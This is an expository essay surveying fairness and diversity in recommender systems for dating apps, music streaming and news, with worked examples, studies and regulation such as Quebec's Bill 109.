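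Marriage records show a similar pattern. In states and years where people searched more for Tinder, which has no race filter, a smaller share of new marriages were between people of the same race. A rise of one standard deviation in Tinder's popularity was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in that share. But Tinder also differs from its rivals in its size and users, and the popularity of eHarmony, which does have a race filter, was also associated with a fall, though a smaller one.

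### Grindr's ethnicity filter and its defenders

Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, let paying users filter people by labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "Latino". They could still use the filter to exclude people by race after Grindr banned phrases such as "No Asians" from profiles, according to The Conversation's *Grindr is deleting its ethnicity filter but racism is still rife in online dating*.

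On 1 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, Grindr said it would remove its ethnicity filter in its next release. Users had accused it of hypocrisy after it posted a message supporting the movement days earlier. Inverse's *Grindr said it wouldn't allow filtering by ethnicity but still does* reported that the filter remained through five more updates. Grindr blamed the delay on a change of ownership and set a new deadline of 30 June.

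Removing the ethnicity filter was meant to protect minority users, but some Black users told reporters that the filter had shielded them from racial slurs and from white men who fetishised them. The Business Standard's *Grindr to remove 'ethnicity filter' after years of complaints* describes a man at a club night for Black and Asian people whose screen showed no Black men until he filtered out the white ones. If 5 per cent of local users are Black and a screen shows the nearest 100 people, a Black man who wants to meet other Black men will find about five. An ethnicity filter lets members of a minority find each other, but it also lets members of the majority exclude them.

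This defence is strong when members of a minority are searching for each other, but it doesn't require a filter that anyone can use to hide any group. For example, an app could offer opt-in groups and let members limit who can see or message them. People would still need to state their ethnicity or interests, and outsiders who fetishise a group might join it, but no user could hide a whole race with one setting.

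### The options in "Debiasing Desire"

The best-known proposal for redesigning these apps is in *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018), which examined the 25 highest-grossing dating apps in the United States. Nineteen asked users for their own race or ethnicity, 17 let them search or filter by it, and 11 asked which ethnicity they preferred in a partner.

Like Stray and colleagues, they argue that no design is neutral. They want to change harmful patterns while leaving the final decision to users. Apps could remove race filters, or let people sort by other criteria, such as political views or relationship history. The Japanese app 9Monsters groups its users into nine types of fictional monster, which might draw attention away from race. Apps could also ban racial preferences in profiles, as Hornet does, publish advice on respectful behaviour, or adjust their algorithms to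 show a more varied set of people.

Preferences seem to respond a little to experience. The sociologist Kevin Lewis found in 2013 that OkCupid users who replied to a message from someone of another race then started more interracial conversations, but the effect faded within about a week. OkCupid also once told badly matched pairs that they were highly compatible, and they got on better than they otherwise would have. That shows the power of suggestion, but the company had to lie to its users, so the experiment is a poor model for reform.

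*An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms to Decrease Racial Homogamy* (2021) tested several of these ideas in a simulated society. Many had only small effects on long-term interracial relationships, and the results depended on assumptions about life outside the app. The changes that worked tended to conflict with the platform's commercial goals. A simulation cannot show how real people would react, but these results are a reason to expect less from a redesign than its advocates hope. By 2019 the industry had mostly acted on other kinds of bias. Hutson (2019) praised new gender options, pronouns and a campaign against HIV stigma in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*.

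### Are racial preferences wrong?

The philosopher Robin Zheng rejects the common defence that preferring one race is no different from preferring blondes in *Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering* (2016), an essay on men who seek out Asian women. Zheng argues that even if a man's preference has an innocent origin, Asian women carry a burden that blondes do not. They have to wonder whether a partner values them or would be as happy with any other Asian woman, and they repeatedly meet the same stereotypes. Maxwell (2026), in *Dating Site Set to Launch Later This Year*, reported a backlash in August against a planned San Francisco site that would introduce Asian women to white men, a pairing the site called the city's "most in-demand".

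Zheng writes about people whom others pursue because of their race, whereas the OkCupid figures concern people whom others ignore. Tom O'Shea covers both in *Sexual Desire and Structural Injustice* (2021), arguing that a pattern of attraction can be unjust when the social forces that shape desire add to the disadvantages a group already faces. The pattern can be unjust even if no individual has done anything wrong, but O'Shea thinks people share a responsibility for correcting it.

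Raja Halwani defends private choice in *Racial Sexual Desires* (2017). On this view, a person can be attracted to some races and not others without thinking less of anyone, so the preference alone does not make them racist. People also cannot change whom they find attractive just by deciding to, and dating someone out of duty would not benefit that person.

In *Does Anyone Have the Right to Sex?* (2018), Amia Srinivasan accepts that nobody is obliged to desire anyone else and that nobody has a right to be desired. But she argues that who counts as desirable is still a political question, and that people can examine their desires and sometimes find that those desires change.

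Even critics of racial preferences in dating do not claim that individuals owe each other dates. People disagree about whether we ought to question our own tastes, and a dating company does not have to settle that, but it does have to decide whom to show. The legal scholar Elizabeth Emens made a similar distinction for governments in *Intimate Discrimination* (2009), arguing that the state should leave individual choices alone but examine how its own rules affect who meets whom. A company that ranks profiles has at least as much influence over who meets whom, and its users can reasonably expect a fair chance of being seen.

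### Amplifying a preference or overriding it

Suppose an app has equal numbers of Black and white users, and people like 60 per cent of the white profiles they see and 40 per cent of the Black ones. The table shows how the app's choice of profiles changes the result.

| White and Black profiles shown, out of 100 | Total likes | Likes for a white user per like for a Black user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60 | Black users get none |
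| 60 and 40 | 52 | 2.25 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 40 and 60 | 48 | 1 |

With equal exposure, white users get 1.5 times as many likes, which reflects the users' own preference. Showing profiles in proportion to their popularity amplifies that preference, even though it sounds fair, because the preference then affects both what people see and what they like. The ratio rises to 2.25. In the last row, the app shows white users less often so that likes are equal. An app overrides a preference only if it disregards what a user has explicitly asked for, such as by showing people they have excluded. Moving from the second row to the third doesn't override anyone's preference, and it loses 2 likes out of 52.

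The drop from the first row to the third is much larger, at 10 likes in 60. The actual loss of likes would depend on how much an app already amplifies users' racial preferences, and on whether it could identify users who would like a Black profile.

This distinction was central to a Dutch case. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, describe Breeze, a small app that shows users only a handful of people a day and arranges dates in person. It has no race filter and doesn't ask about ethnicity, and its matching algorithm doesn't use photographs. Some users still complained of too little ethnic diversity, and the company began to suspect that the algorithm was showing dark-skinned people less often. It took the question to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

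The Institute decided in September 2023 that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. It concluded that the algorithm discriminated indirectly and that Breeze had to prevent this because it had offered no justification. Correcting the effect would not count as favouring dark-skinned users, because it would only make their position more equal. The decision is advisory and rests on Breeze's own suspicions rather than statistics. It does not settle whether an app may reproduce a preference without amplifying it.

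Breeze would find it hard to check its progress because European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity. There is an exception for users who consent, but it would produce figures only for those who volunteered. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could instead reduce popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular people even more than their popularity justifies. This needs no racial labels, but it would remove only the part of the gap that comes from popularity.

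### Sharing out matches more evenly

Tomita and Yokoyama tested a way to do this. They aim for envy-freeness, which means that no user would expect more matches if they swapped their places in other people's lists for somebody else's. Maximising total matches badly violates this rule, so they maximise the product of users' expected matches instead of the sum. If one option gives two people 9 matches and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4, the first has the higher sum (10 against 9), but the second has the higher product (20 against 9). In tests with artificial data and records from a Japanese dating platform, the method removed almost all envy while keeping the number of matches competitive.

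Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, think most companies care less about fairness than about keeping customers. In their data from a large dating platform, people with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and the first few matches made the most difference. Their method ranks people by how much a match would raise the chance that each side stays. In simulations and tests on the platform's data, it kept more users than methods designed to increase matches or fairness. The method gives a company a selfish reason to help people who get little attention, but no reason to help those who would stay or leave regardless.

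Neither study looked at race, and both methods take users' probabilities of liking each other as given. If prejudice lowers a Black user's chances with nearly everyone, that user may have nothing to gain from anyone else's places in the rankings and still get few matches. These methods can limit how much the app adds to the effect of users' preferences, but they don't remove the preferences.

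## Music streaming: personal taste, artists' gender and national culture

A song can go to a million people at once, unlike a match on a dating app. Artists on a streaming service compete with each other, because services mostly pay them according to how often people play their music, so those whose songs few people come across earn little. Governments also take an interest, since a small country's musicians may struggle to earn a living if its people mostly play foreign songs.

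### Podcasts on Spotify

The best experiment on personalised listening used podcasts rather than songs. In April 2019, Spotify put a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling the shelf. Some users got the podcasts that a model predicted they would follow, based mainly on the music they played. The others got the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

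Over two weeks, personalisation led users to play 28.9 per cent more podcasts. The baseline was only about 0.08 podcasts per user because most people played none. The gain came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, while those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

Personalisation also changed the variety of what people heard across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.5 per cent lower with the personalised shelf, while aggregate diversity was 6 per cent higher. Holtz and colleagues warn that the 11.5 per cent figure isn't strictly causal, because personalisation also changed who played podcasts. But they still found a fall in individual diversity when they estimated the effect only on people who would have listened with either shelf.

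### Three listeners and two kinds of diversity

The two measures were:

individual diversity = −Σ over categories of (share of listening × ln of that share)

aggregate diversity = average over listeners of (1 − cos(listener's shares, average shares))²

Individual diversity is zero if a person listens to only one category and rises as they spread their listening over more categories. The cosine between two sets of shares is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no categories in common, so aggregate diversity rises as listeners become less like the average listener.

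The table applies these formulas to three invented listeners who each play three shows.

| Recommendations | Mina | Noah | Olga | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity | Different shows played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three hits | Comedy, news, crime | Comedy, news, crime | Comedy, news, crime | 1.10 | 0 | 3 |
| Each person's favourite category | 3 comedy | 3 news | 3 crime | 0 | 0.18 | 9 |
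| Mostly the favourite category | 2 comedy, 1 news | 2 news, 1 crime | 2 crime, 1 comedy | 0.64 | 0.05 | 9 |

Moving from the first row to the second narrows what each person hears and makes the three people's listening less alike, as Spotify's personalised shelf did. It also gives nine shows an audience instead of three, which benefits their makers. The last row keeps all nine shows and gives each listener some variety, so a service doesn't have to choose between giving everyone the same hits and giving each person a single category.

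Recommendations can also have the opposite effect. Suppose four people each like a different song, and a new recommender leads all of them to play the same two. Each person now hears more songs, but only two songs still have listeners. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar that found a similar pattern in shopping, where individual diversity stayed the same or rose while aggregate diversity fell. The two studies used different measures, algorithms and baselines. Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of recommendations, whereas Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with a personal one.

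The Spotify result is solid evidence about what people try first, but weaker evidence about settled habits. People who listened because of the personalised recommendations played about 1.5 podcasts each, which leaves little room for variety. Some podcasts also have several category labels, so part of the measured fall in variety may be due to the personalised shows having fewer labels. An earlier study of Spotify listening records, by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, is closer to everyday use. It found that the music people chose for themselves was more varied than the music an algorithm chose, and that people with varied habits were less likely to leave the service. If variety helps to keep users, Spotify has a commercial reason to care about it.

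Podcast plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or the user's library, also rose by about 10 per cent. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change what people seek out. A simpler explanation is that people who had found a show on the home screen went looking for the next episode.

### Feedback loops over two years

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of a recommender learning from choices it had already influenced, a process whose effects a two-week experiment can't show. They started from the records of 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people play. Each time, a simulated user either picked an artist from the recommender's top 20 or chose independently from a mixture of current hits, old favourites and unfamiliar names. The researchers retrained the recommender on these choices every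 month. They tried eight recommenders and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

After two years, users who relied more on recommendations spread their plays more evenly across artists than users who relied on them less. But each person's listening had become less even over that time, regardless of how much they relied on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume, and that studies that look only at the end point miss this.

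Their results don't fully support that conclusion, because users who never followed a recommendation also narrowed their listening, which a loop can't explain. At least part of the narrowing must come from the assumptions about independent choice, under which 40 per cent of the options were old favourites and another 40 per cent were current hits. The measure also records how evenly someone divides their plays, not how many new artists they find. With one recommender, evenness improved although users were only shifting plays among artists they already knew.

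In the simulation, plays became only slightly more concentrated on popular artists, which doesn't support the fear that everyone will end up with the same music. The same method applied to Amazon purchases produced much stronger concentration, and one recommender sent nearly all the extra demand to the bestsellers.

### What artists wanted

Feedback loops matter to artists because those who are recommended little at first can end up being recommended even less. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine artists for *Break the Loop*, two women and seven men, whose music ranged from flamenco to hip-hop. The artists mostly opposed steering listeners towards any style of music, but all nine agreed that services should promote women. One pointed out that women are half of the world's population. Another wanted half of all recommendations to go to women and 20 to 30 per cent to local artists.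 The artists preferred a gradual change, and one feared that listeners would otherwise resent it and leave.

Nine artists are too few to represent a profession, but researchers seldom ask providers for their views. The artists' distinction between style and gender resembles Pinterest's decision to personalise the clothes and vary the models. That distinction is harder to make in music, because a singer's voice is part of the sound and some listeners may prefer lower or higher voices.

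### How far down the first woman appears

Ferraro and colleagues then trained a common collaborative filtering model on Last.fm listening records. In the larger of their two datasets, women made up 23 per cent of the solo artists whose gender was known and accounted for 25.3 per cent of what users played. They made up 25.4 per cent of the artists in the system's top-ten recommendations. Measured against past listening, these recommendations were almost perfectly representative.

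However, the first man appeared on average between first and second place in the lists, and the first woman in about eighth. In a random order, she would have appeared between fourth and fifth. The gap was wider for individual tracks, with the first man at about the sixth track and the first woman at about the 26th.

These averages can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The system may have placed women low in most people's lists, or it may have recommended many women to some listeners and hardly any to others. If women make up a quarter of all recommendations, they could be a quarter of everybody's list, or half of some people's lists and absent from the rest. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since re-ranking a top ten can't help if it contains no women.

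Replacing personalised lists with one list of hits would have put a woman near the top in this dataset, presumably because a few female stars were so popular. But the hits were by only 336 different artists, compared with 15,194 under personalisation. Women as a group can therefore benefit from a ranking that leaves out nearly all female artists.

### Moving men down the list

Ferraro and colleagues' re-ranking rule moves every man down by a fixed number of places. If the number is seven, the man in first place drops to eighth, so a woman who was sixth overtakes all the men above her. A woman who was 20th still ranks below the man who was first. The order among the women and among the men stays the same. Unlike LinkedIn's method, the rule sets no target share.

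The researchers tested the rule in 20 simulated rounds. In each round, every user listened to all ten recommended artists, and the system added those plays to the user's history and retrained. With men moved down seven places, the average positions of the first man and the first woman became roughly equal over time. The system also needed less correction in later rounds, because it began to recommend more women by itself.

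Accuracy fell as a result, by 4.9 per cent with a shift of seven places and by 15 per cent with a shift of 20. The accuracy score gives most credit for placing artists a user really plays near the top. These figures probably overstate the loss to listeners, because the test counts a recommendation as good only if the user already played the artist, so a singer they would love but have never come across counts as a miss.

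The gain was also smaller than the artists had hoped. The seven-place shift raised women's share of the recommendations by less than two percentage points, to about 27 per cent. Even the 20-place shift added only a little over six points. Making the first man and the first woman equally easy to find was much simpler than filling half the list with women.

### Whether the correction could be temporary

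Bauer and Ferraro's *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* casts doubt on whether a service could correct its lists for a while and then rely on the recommender to promote women by itself. They ran a similar simulation on a smaller dataset with other rules. One rule moved the highest-ranked woman to first place, and another alternated women and men. Both put a woman first, and alternation gave women half the places, but these figures barely changed from one round to the next. None of the rules broke the feedback loop, so a service would have to keep applying them.

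Moving one woman to the top of the list cut the accuracy score by 13 per cent, even though the number of good matches in the top ten hardly changed. The score weights first place so heavily that a single swap can make the recommendations look much less accurate.

Both simulations assume that people play whatever the system recommends, although real listeners skip songs. This assumption makes it easy for a new ranking to change listening habits. Research by Avriel Epps-Darling and colleagues offers a little evidence from real use of music streaming. It found that people who were recommended more women artists also played more women artists when they chose for themselves. That could mean that recommendations shape taste or that they follow it. Pinterest settled a similar question with a field experiment, and a streaming service could do the same.

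### Commonality

All these methods adjust one person's list at a time. A partly different team, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, proposed judging a recommender by what its whole audience has in common. They took the idea from public broadcasting, which aims to give a society varied culture and a shared experience of it. Human editors, answerable to people who know the field, choose categories of neglected work, such as music from West Africa. Commonality then measures how likely it is that every user becomes familiar with each category:

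familiarity = Σ over positions k of (chance that the user stops at k × share of the category's works in the top k)

commonality = Π over users of familiarity

Suppose editors choose ten West African albums. The table compares two systems for three listeners. For simplicity, it treats familiarity as the share of the ten albums that each listener encounters.

| System | Mina | Noah | Olga | Average familiarity | Commonality |
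|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.027 |

The personalised system delivers more West African music in total but scores zero, because Olga hears none of it. If the score were an average, the amount Mina hears would make up for that.

Giving each listener a varied list would not solve the problem. If Mina's list included West African music, Noah's Central Asian music and Olga's Andean music, all three would have variety, but commonality would be zero in every category. Commonality is closer to Sunstein's concern for shared experience than any measure of individual diversity, though it still doesn't guarantee that people hear the same works. The score would be the same if each listener came across a different three of the ten albums.

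Ferraro and colleagues raised commonality by mixing two lists for each user, one ranked by predicted taste and the other made up of items from the editors' categories. A weighted coin flip decided which list supplied each item. Changing the weight raised commonality while accuracy fell smoothly, so a service could choose how much accuracy to give up for more commonality.

In tests on listening records from Last.fm, commonality ranked 12 recommenders in much the same order as an existing measure of variety within lists (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is full agreement). It therefore added little to the comparison, though none of the systems aimed to give listeners a shared experience. Commonality also falls to zero if even one listener hears nothing from a category, so a service that allowed people to opt out of categories could never score well.

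### Canada's Online Streaming Act

Lawmakers who set national content rules face the same choice between totals and individual lists. Canada has had such rules for music on radio for decades, and French-language stations must normally play at least 65 per cent of their popular vocal music in French. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 brought internet services such as Spotify and Netflix under the regulator that oversees radio, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC).

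The Act lets the CRTC set conditions on "discoverability", meaning how easily people can come across Canadian works, including works made in French. But it forbids the CRTC from requiring a specific algorithm or source code. The CRTC can therefore ask a service for a result, such as greater prominence for Canadian songs, and the service decides how to achieve it.

The Act was still in force in 2026, and by late August the CRTC was going ahead with rules on Canadian content, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Diffusion en continu*. Trade talks between Canada and the United States had just broken down, and Canada's ambassador confirmed that one of the disagreements was over the amount of French-language content on American streaming services.

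### Quebec's law on French-language content

Quebec, where most people speak French, has passed its own law. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reported that the province's legislature unanimously adopted Bill 109 in December 2025. The culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, had said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes."

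The law covers audio and video services as well as makers of smart televisions and other connected devices, as Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes* explains. Services that meet certain criteria must register with the government and make it easy to set their interfaces to French. The government can also regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of works originally made in French. As introduced, the bill also amended Quebec's charter of human rights to include a right to discover and access such works, according to *Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms*.

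At the end of August 2026 the law was not yet in force, so it did not require anything of recommenders. The province still had to set up an oversight office and issue regulations on which services the law covers and what they must do (Geist, 2026, *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online...*).

The effect of those regulations will depend on what the minimum applies to. Suppose a service recommends ten songs to each of three listeners, and the minimum is 20 per cent French. If the minimum applies to the catalogue, no recommendation has to change. If it applies to all 30 recommendations together, the service can give six French songs to the one listener who already plays them and none to the others. If it applies to each list, each listener gets at least two. Only this last version requires the service to recommend French music to people who don't already listen to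 it, which overrides their predicted taste.

The federal and Quebec laws also use different criteria. Quebec's law is about language, so a French-language song by a Parisian could qualify, while an English song by a Montreal band would not. Under the federal Act, which focuses on Canadian works, the reverse could be true.

### The platforms' objections

CCIA is a technology trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. Its *Trade Implications of Québec's Cultural Sovereignty Streaming Act, Bill 109* (2025) called the bill broad, highly prescriptive and a significant barrier to digital trade for American companies. Geist notes that the United States Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has since raised the law directly with Canada.

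Geist, a Canadian law professor who opposed the bill, argues that a required proportion of French-language works amounts to a quota, which a service could meet by dropping English-language works instead of adding French ones. This is a serious problem for video services, which pay for a limited catalogue. It matters less for music, because the big services already carry most of what labels release, and the main dispute is over how prominently they display it. Geist also thinks the law is unconstitutional, because broadcasting is a federal responsibility, and expects the federal government to support a challenge if the law takes effect.

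During the debate on the federal Act, YouTube objected that people would skip recommendations they didn't want, and that the system would take the skips as a sign of poor quality and stop recommending the same works elsewhere. A Quebec singer could then gain listeners in Montreal but lose them in Paris. The opposite happened in the *Break the Loop* simulation, where the system learned from a boost to recommend women more often. The predictions differ because YouTube assumed that listeners would skip the added songs, while the simulated listeners played all of them.

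YouTube's argument gives services good reason to choose the added songs carefully, but it only weakly supports adding none. A service can pick the French songs each listener is most likely to enjoy, as the coin-toss method does with its categories. It can also leave skips of required songs out of the training data.

### Who should decide what a culture hears

Listeners have a strong claim to recommendations that match their own taste. Playing music through headphones harms nobody, and listeners have often paid for the service and know what they enjoy better than a government minister does. Even the artists who wanted more women in recommendations objected to telling people which styles to like.

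But listeners already lack full control over their recommended playlists. Burke and colleagues describe an imaginary music service that earns more by favouring popular artists, which makes it harder for lesser-known artists to build an audience. A rule that changes the ranking may therefore limit the company's choices more than the listener's.

One person who plays an English-language hit does no noticeable harm to music in French. But if almost everyone does, musicians who sing in French may lose the income they need, and concert venues may lose the acts they rely on, even if many of those listeners would regret the loss. No listener can prevent this by changing their own playlist, but they can vote for a law. A unanimous vote by their representatives is some evidence of what people want as citizens, much as a survey can reveal a preference that clicks do not.

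This argument needs evidence that recommenders are part of the problem. *Écoute musicale en ligne* (2026), a study by Quebec's Commissaire à la langue française (French language commissioner), examines the place of French and of national artists in music listening in Quebec, Canada and 24 countries. Figures like these can show that local music is struggling, but not how much of that is due to recommenders rather than to taste, marketing or the size of the local industry.

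A legislature can also define a culture too narrowly. A minimum for French-language music would not help a Quebec singer who records in Innu, an Indigenous language with far fewer speakers. French may be under threat in North America, but it is still the dominant language in Quebec.

On balance, a state has a better claim than the listener to decide what a service must make easy to find, but not what people play. A row of French-language songs on the home screen is within that limit because people can scroll past it. Requiring a minimum share of French-language songs in automatic playlists is harder to defend because the songs start without anyone choosing them, although listeners can skip a song more easily than on the radio.

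A public broadcaster needs less justification than a state, because it chooses only for its own service and people can listen elsewhere. Its editors can also promote an Innu singer without waiting for a legislature to define a category. This works only if the editors are independent of the government of the day, and Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that this independence can be fragile.

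## News recommenders with a public mission

Newspapers and public broadcasters chose what people saw long before recommenders existed. An editor fills a front page knowing that every reader will skip some of it. The BBC now publishes about 200 items a day, far more than anyone reads. Publishers increasingly let a recommender decide which items each visitor sees, and they then have to decide whether it should do an editor's job or only predict the next click. Ranking social media posts is a separate problem, because the platforms don't produce the news and mainly aim to entertain.

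### Why publishers claim a duty to the public

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes two jobs that the media do in a democracy. They inform citizens, who need to choose between politicians and hold them to account, and they provide a forum where people can encounter each other's opinions. Personalisation can help to inform people, since they differ in what they already know and how much detail they want. But it can damage the forum if everyone gets different stories, which was Sunstein's worry about the Daily Me. Readers might still be satisfied, because none of them can see the loss from their own screen, so reader satisfaction can't measure how well a publisher provides that forum.

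Clicks don't even measure satisfaction well. A reader may click on an exaggerated headline, which the system records as a success, then feel cheated and eventually stop visiting.

The duty to inform is also a reason to personalise. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) cites a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which almost 40 per cent of people avoided some or all news. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of it, and a worthy selection cannot inform them if they never open it. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) calls for publishers to keep using recommenders but stop tuning them only for clicks and short-term revenue.

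### Four models of democracy

What a news recommender should show depends on what role citizens should play in a democracy. Helberger set out liberal, participatory and deliberative views of that role and briefly discussed a critical one. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) turned all four into requirements for a list of articles. Suppose Petra reads mostly about football but has also read two articles opposing a wind farm planned near her town.

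A liberal recommender would give Petra more football, and more about the wind farm if she keeps reading about it, at the length and difficulty she prefers. In this model people decide for themselves what they need to know, and celebrity gossip and cat videos are fine if they choose them freely. Petra still needs to hear about crises and elections, but the rest of the website can cover those. If she ends up reading everything about wind power, Helberger would call the result an "expertise bubble", which could be useful in a democracy that leaves much of the detail to experts.

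A participatory recommender is built on the idea that Petra should take part in politics. It would show her the same main topics as everyone else, including a pension reform she has never clicked on, each in a version that suits her level of knowledge. It would present viewpoints roughly in proportion to their support in society.

Under the deliberative model, people form their opinions by testing them against other people's. Petra would get the case for the wind farm as well as the case against it, in a calm tone and with equal space for each. The system would still personalise her news, using her history to find arguments she has not yet considered.

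A critical recommender reflects the suspicion that calm, reasonable debate favours people who already have power. It would show Petra the views of people the press seldom quotes, such as seasonal workers who live beside the site, even when they express them angrily.

These aims conflict. If there are three views on an issue and one has the support of 10 per cent of the public, the participatory model gives that view one article in ten, the deliberative model one in three, and the critical model more than one in three. Taken literally, the critical model would favour views that are rare because they are false. The researchers behind these models rule out hate speech and conspiracy theories, but an editor has to enforce the rule, because counting viewpoints doesn't show whether a rare view is neglected or discredited.

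Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues consider none of the four models of democracy better than the others and let each media organisation choose. That seems right for one newspaper among many, but it is less satisfactory for a broadcaster that everybody pays for, because its audience will include people who favour each of the four models.

### The RADio measures

To check whether a recommender follows its chosen model, a publisher needs something to measure. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, offer five measures, each of which compares the recommended articles with a reference distribution:

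- Calibration compares their topics, or how difficult they are to read, with what the reader has read before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events in one reader's list with those in another's.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available ones are.
- Representation compares the viewpoints in the list with those available. In practice, the software counts mentions of politicians and parties.
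- Alternative voices compares how much of the list's attention goes to people from minority groups with their share in the available articles.

Every score runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. A high score is not necessarily good, and the table shows which scores are desirable under each model.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
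|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

### A divergence calculation

RADio's score is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the reference distribution, Q the recommended shares and M the average of the two, then:

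divergence = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)), where H = −Σ share × log₂(share)

H measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. If P and Q are identical, H(M) equals the average of H(P) and H(Q). The more P and Q differ, the more H(M) exceeds that average.

Suppose 50 per cent of the available articles about the wind farm oppose it, 30 per cent support it and 20 per cent want it moved out to sea. The recommender has learned that opposition gets clicks, so its shares are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The averages are 65, 22.5 and 12.5 per cent. H is 1.485 for the available articles, 0.884 for the recommended ones and 1.263 for the averages, which gives:

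1.263 − 0.743 − 0.442 = 0.078, and √0.078 = 0.28

The result depends on the reference distribution. The next table compares two lists, this one and one that exactly matches the mix of available articles, with the targets of three models. The inverse target gives each view a share inversely proportional to how common it is.

| Target | Shares wanted (%) | Score for 80/15/5 | Score for 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
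| In proportion (participatory) | 50, 30, 20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Equal (deliberative) | 33, 33, 33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Inverse (critical) | 19, 32, 48 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The clicks-based list is worse than the other list by every standard here, so an editor could reject it without deciding which model is right.

RADio can also account for position by weighting the first article at 1, the second at ½, the third at ⅓ and so on. In a list of five, a single article in favour of the wind farm then carries 44 per cent of the total weight if it comes first and 9 per cent if it comes last.

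The score has two weaknesses. It treats all categories as equally different, so replacing an article with one from a neighbouring party counts as much as replacing it with one from the opposite extreme. It also doesn't record the direction of a difference. If people from minorities are 10 per cent of those mentioned in the available articles, and position in the list is ignored, a list that mentions none of them scores 0.23, and so does a list in which they are 31 per cent. A critical recommender is supposed to score high on alternative voices, but a high score could mean that it has left them out, so anyone using the measure also needs to look at the shares.

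Tests on data from Microsoft's MSN News also gave reason for caution. Four modern recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 for representation, while a random selection scored 0.26. Random selection had the highest divergence on every measure, so judged by these scores alone, it would be the best choice for a critical publisher. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject that conclusion. They also admit that their way of identifying minority voices was crude, since the software counted anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice.

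### The workshops at Ekstra Bladet

Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid that reaches almost 30 per cent of the population online each week, began experimenting with recommenders in 2019. Vrijenhoek reports that personalisation raised its click-through rate by 80 per cent. During the 2022 Danish election, researchers compared readers who got personalised recommendations with readers who got only the editors' front page. The personalised group read more soft news, such as celebrity and lifestyle stories, and, to a lesser extent, saw more about right-wing parties. The researchers called the effect "significant but small" and could not be certain that the recommender caused it.

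In 2024 the newspaper released a large set of its data for a competition to predict readers' clicks. The best entries were about equally accurate, yet news made up 42 per cent of one entry's recommendations and only 4 per cent of another's. A publisher therefore probably has a good deal of room to choose the mix it wants without losing many clicks. If it selects a system on accuracy alone, it gets whatever mix that system happens to produce.

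Vrijenhoek then ran four two-hour workshops where seven to ten of the newspaper's technical, editorial, business and strategy staff designed their own measures. Several of them had never talked to colleagues from the other departments before. One summed up the newsroom's position as "we don't mind being biased", as long as the newsroom chose the bias.

They wanted each block of recommendations to have a mix of topics that reflected the newspaper as a whole, even if a narrower mix would get more clicks. They also wanted hard news near the top, some surprises, and a way to get specialised stories to the few readers interested in them. Different parts of the site could have different aims. A block on the front page would cover the important topics of the day, while the list below an article could aim for the next click. The "page 9 girl", a photograph of a woman in lingerie, would appear only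 for people who had looked for it before.

They did not want equal space for political parties, which one of them saw as a job for public service media. Ekstra Bladet considers its job to be challenging authority, so most of RADio's political measures were of little use to it.

The difficulties began when the researchers turned these ideas into code. The staff had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but they no longer agreed with this definition when they saw the results. They were unsure whether weather and crime counted as hard news. They decided that newsworthy topics were whatever mattered at that moment. Drones, for example, had been a niche interest until people spotted Russian ones over Copenhagen. A recommender would need an up-to-date list of such topics, and the staff were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one. They suggested using AI, though they had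 also asked to understand exactly how every measure worked.

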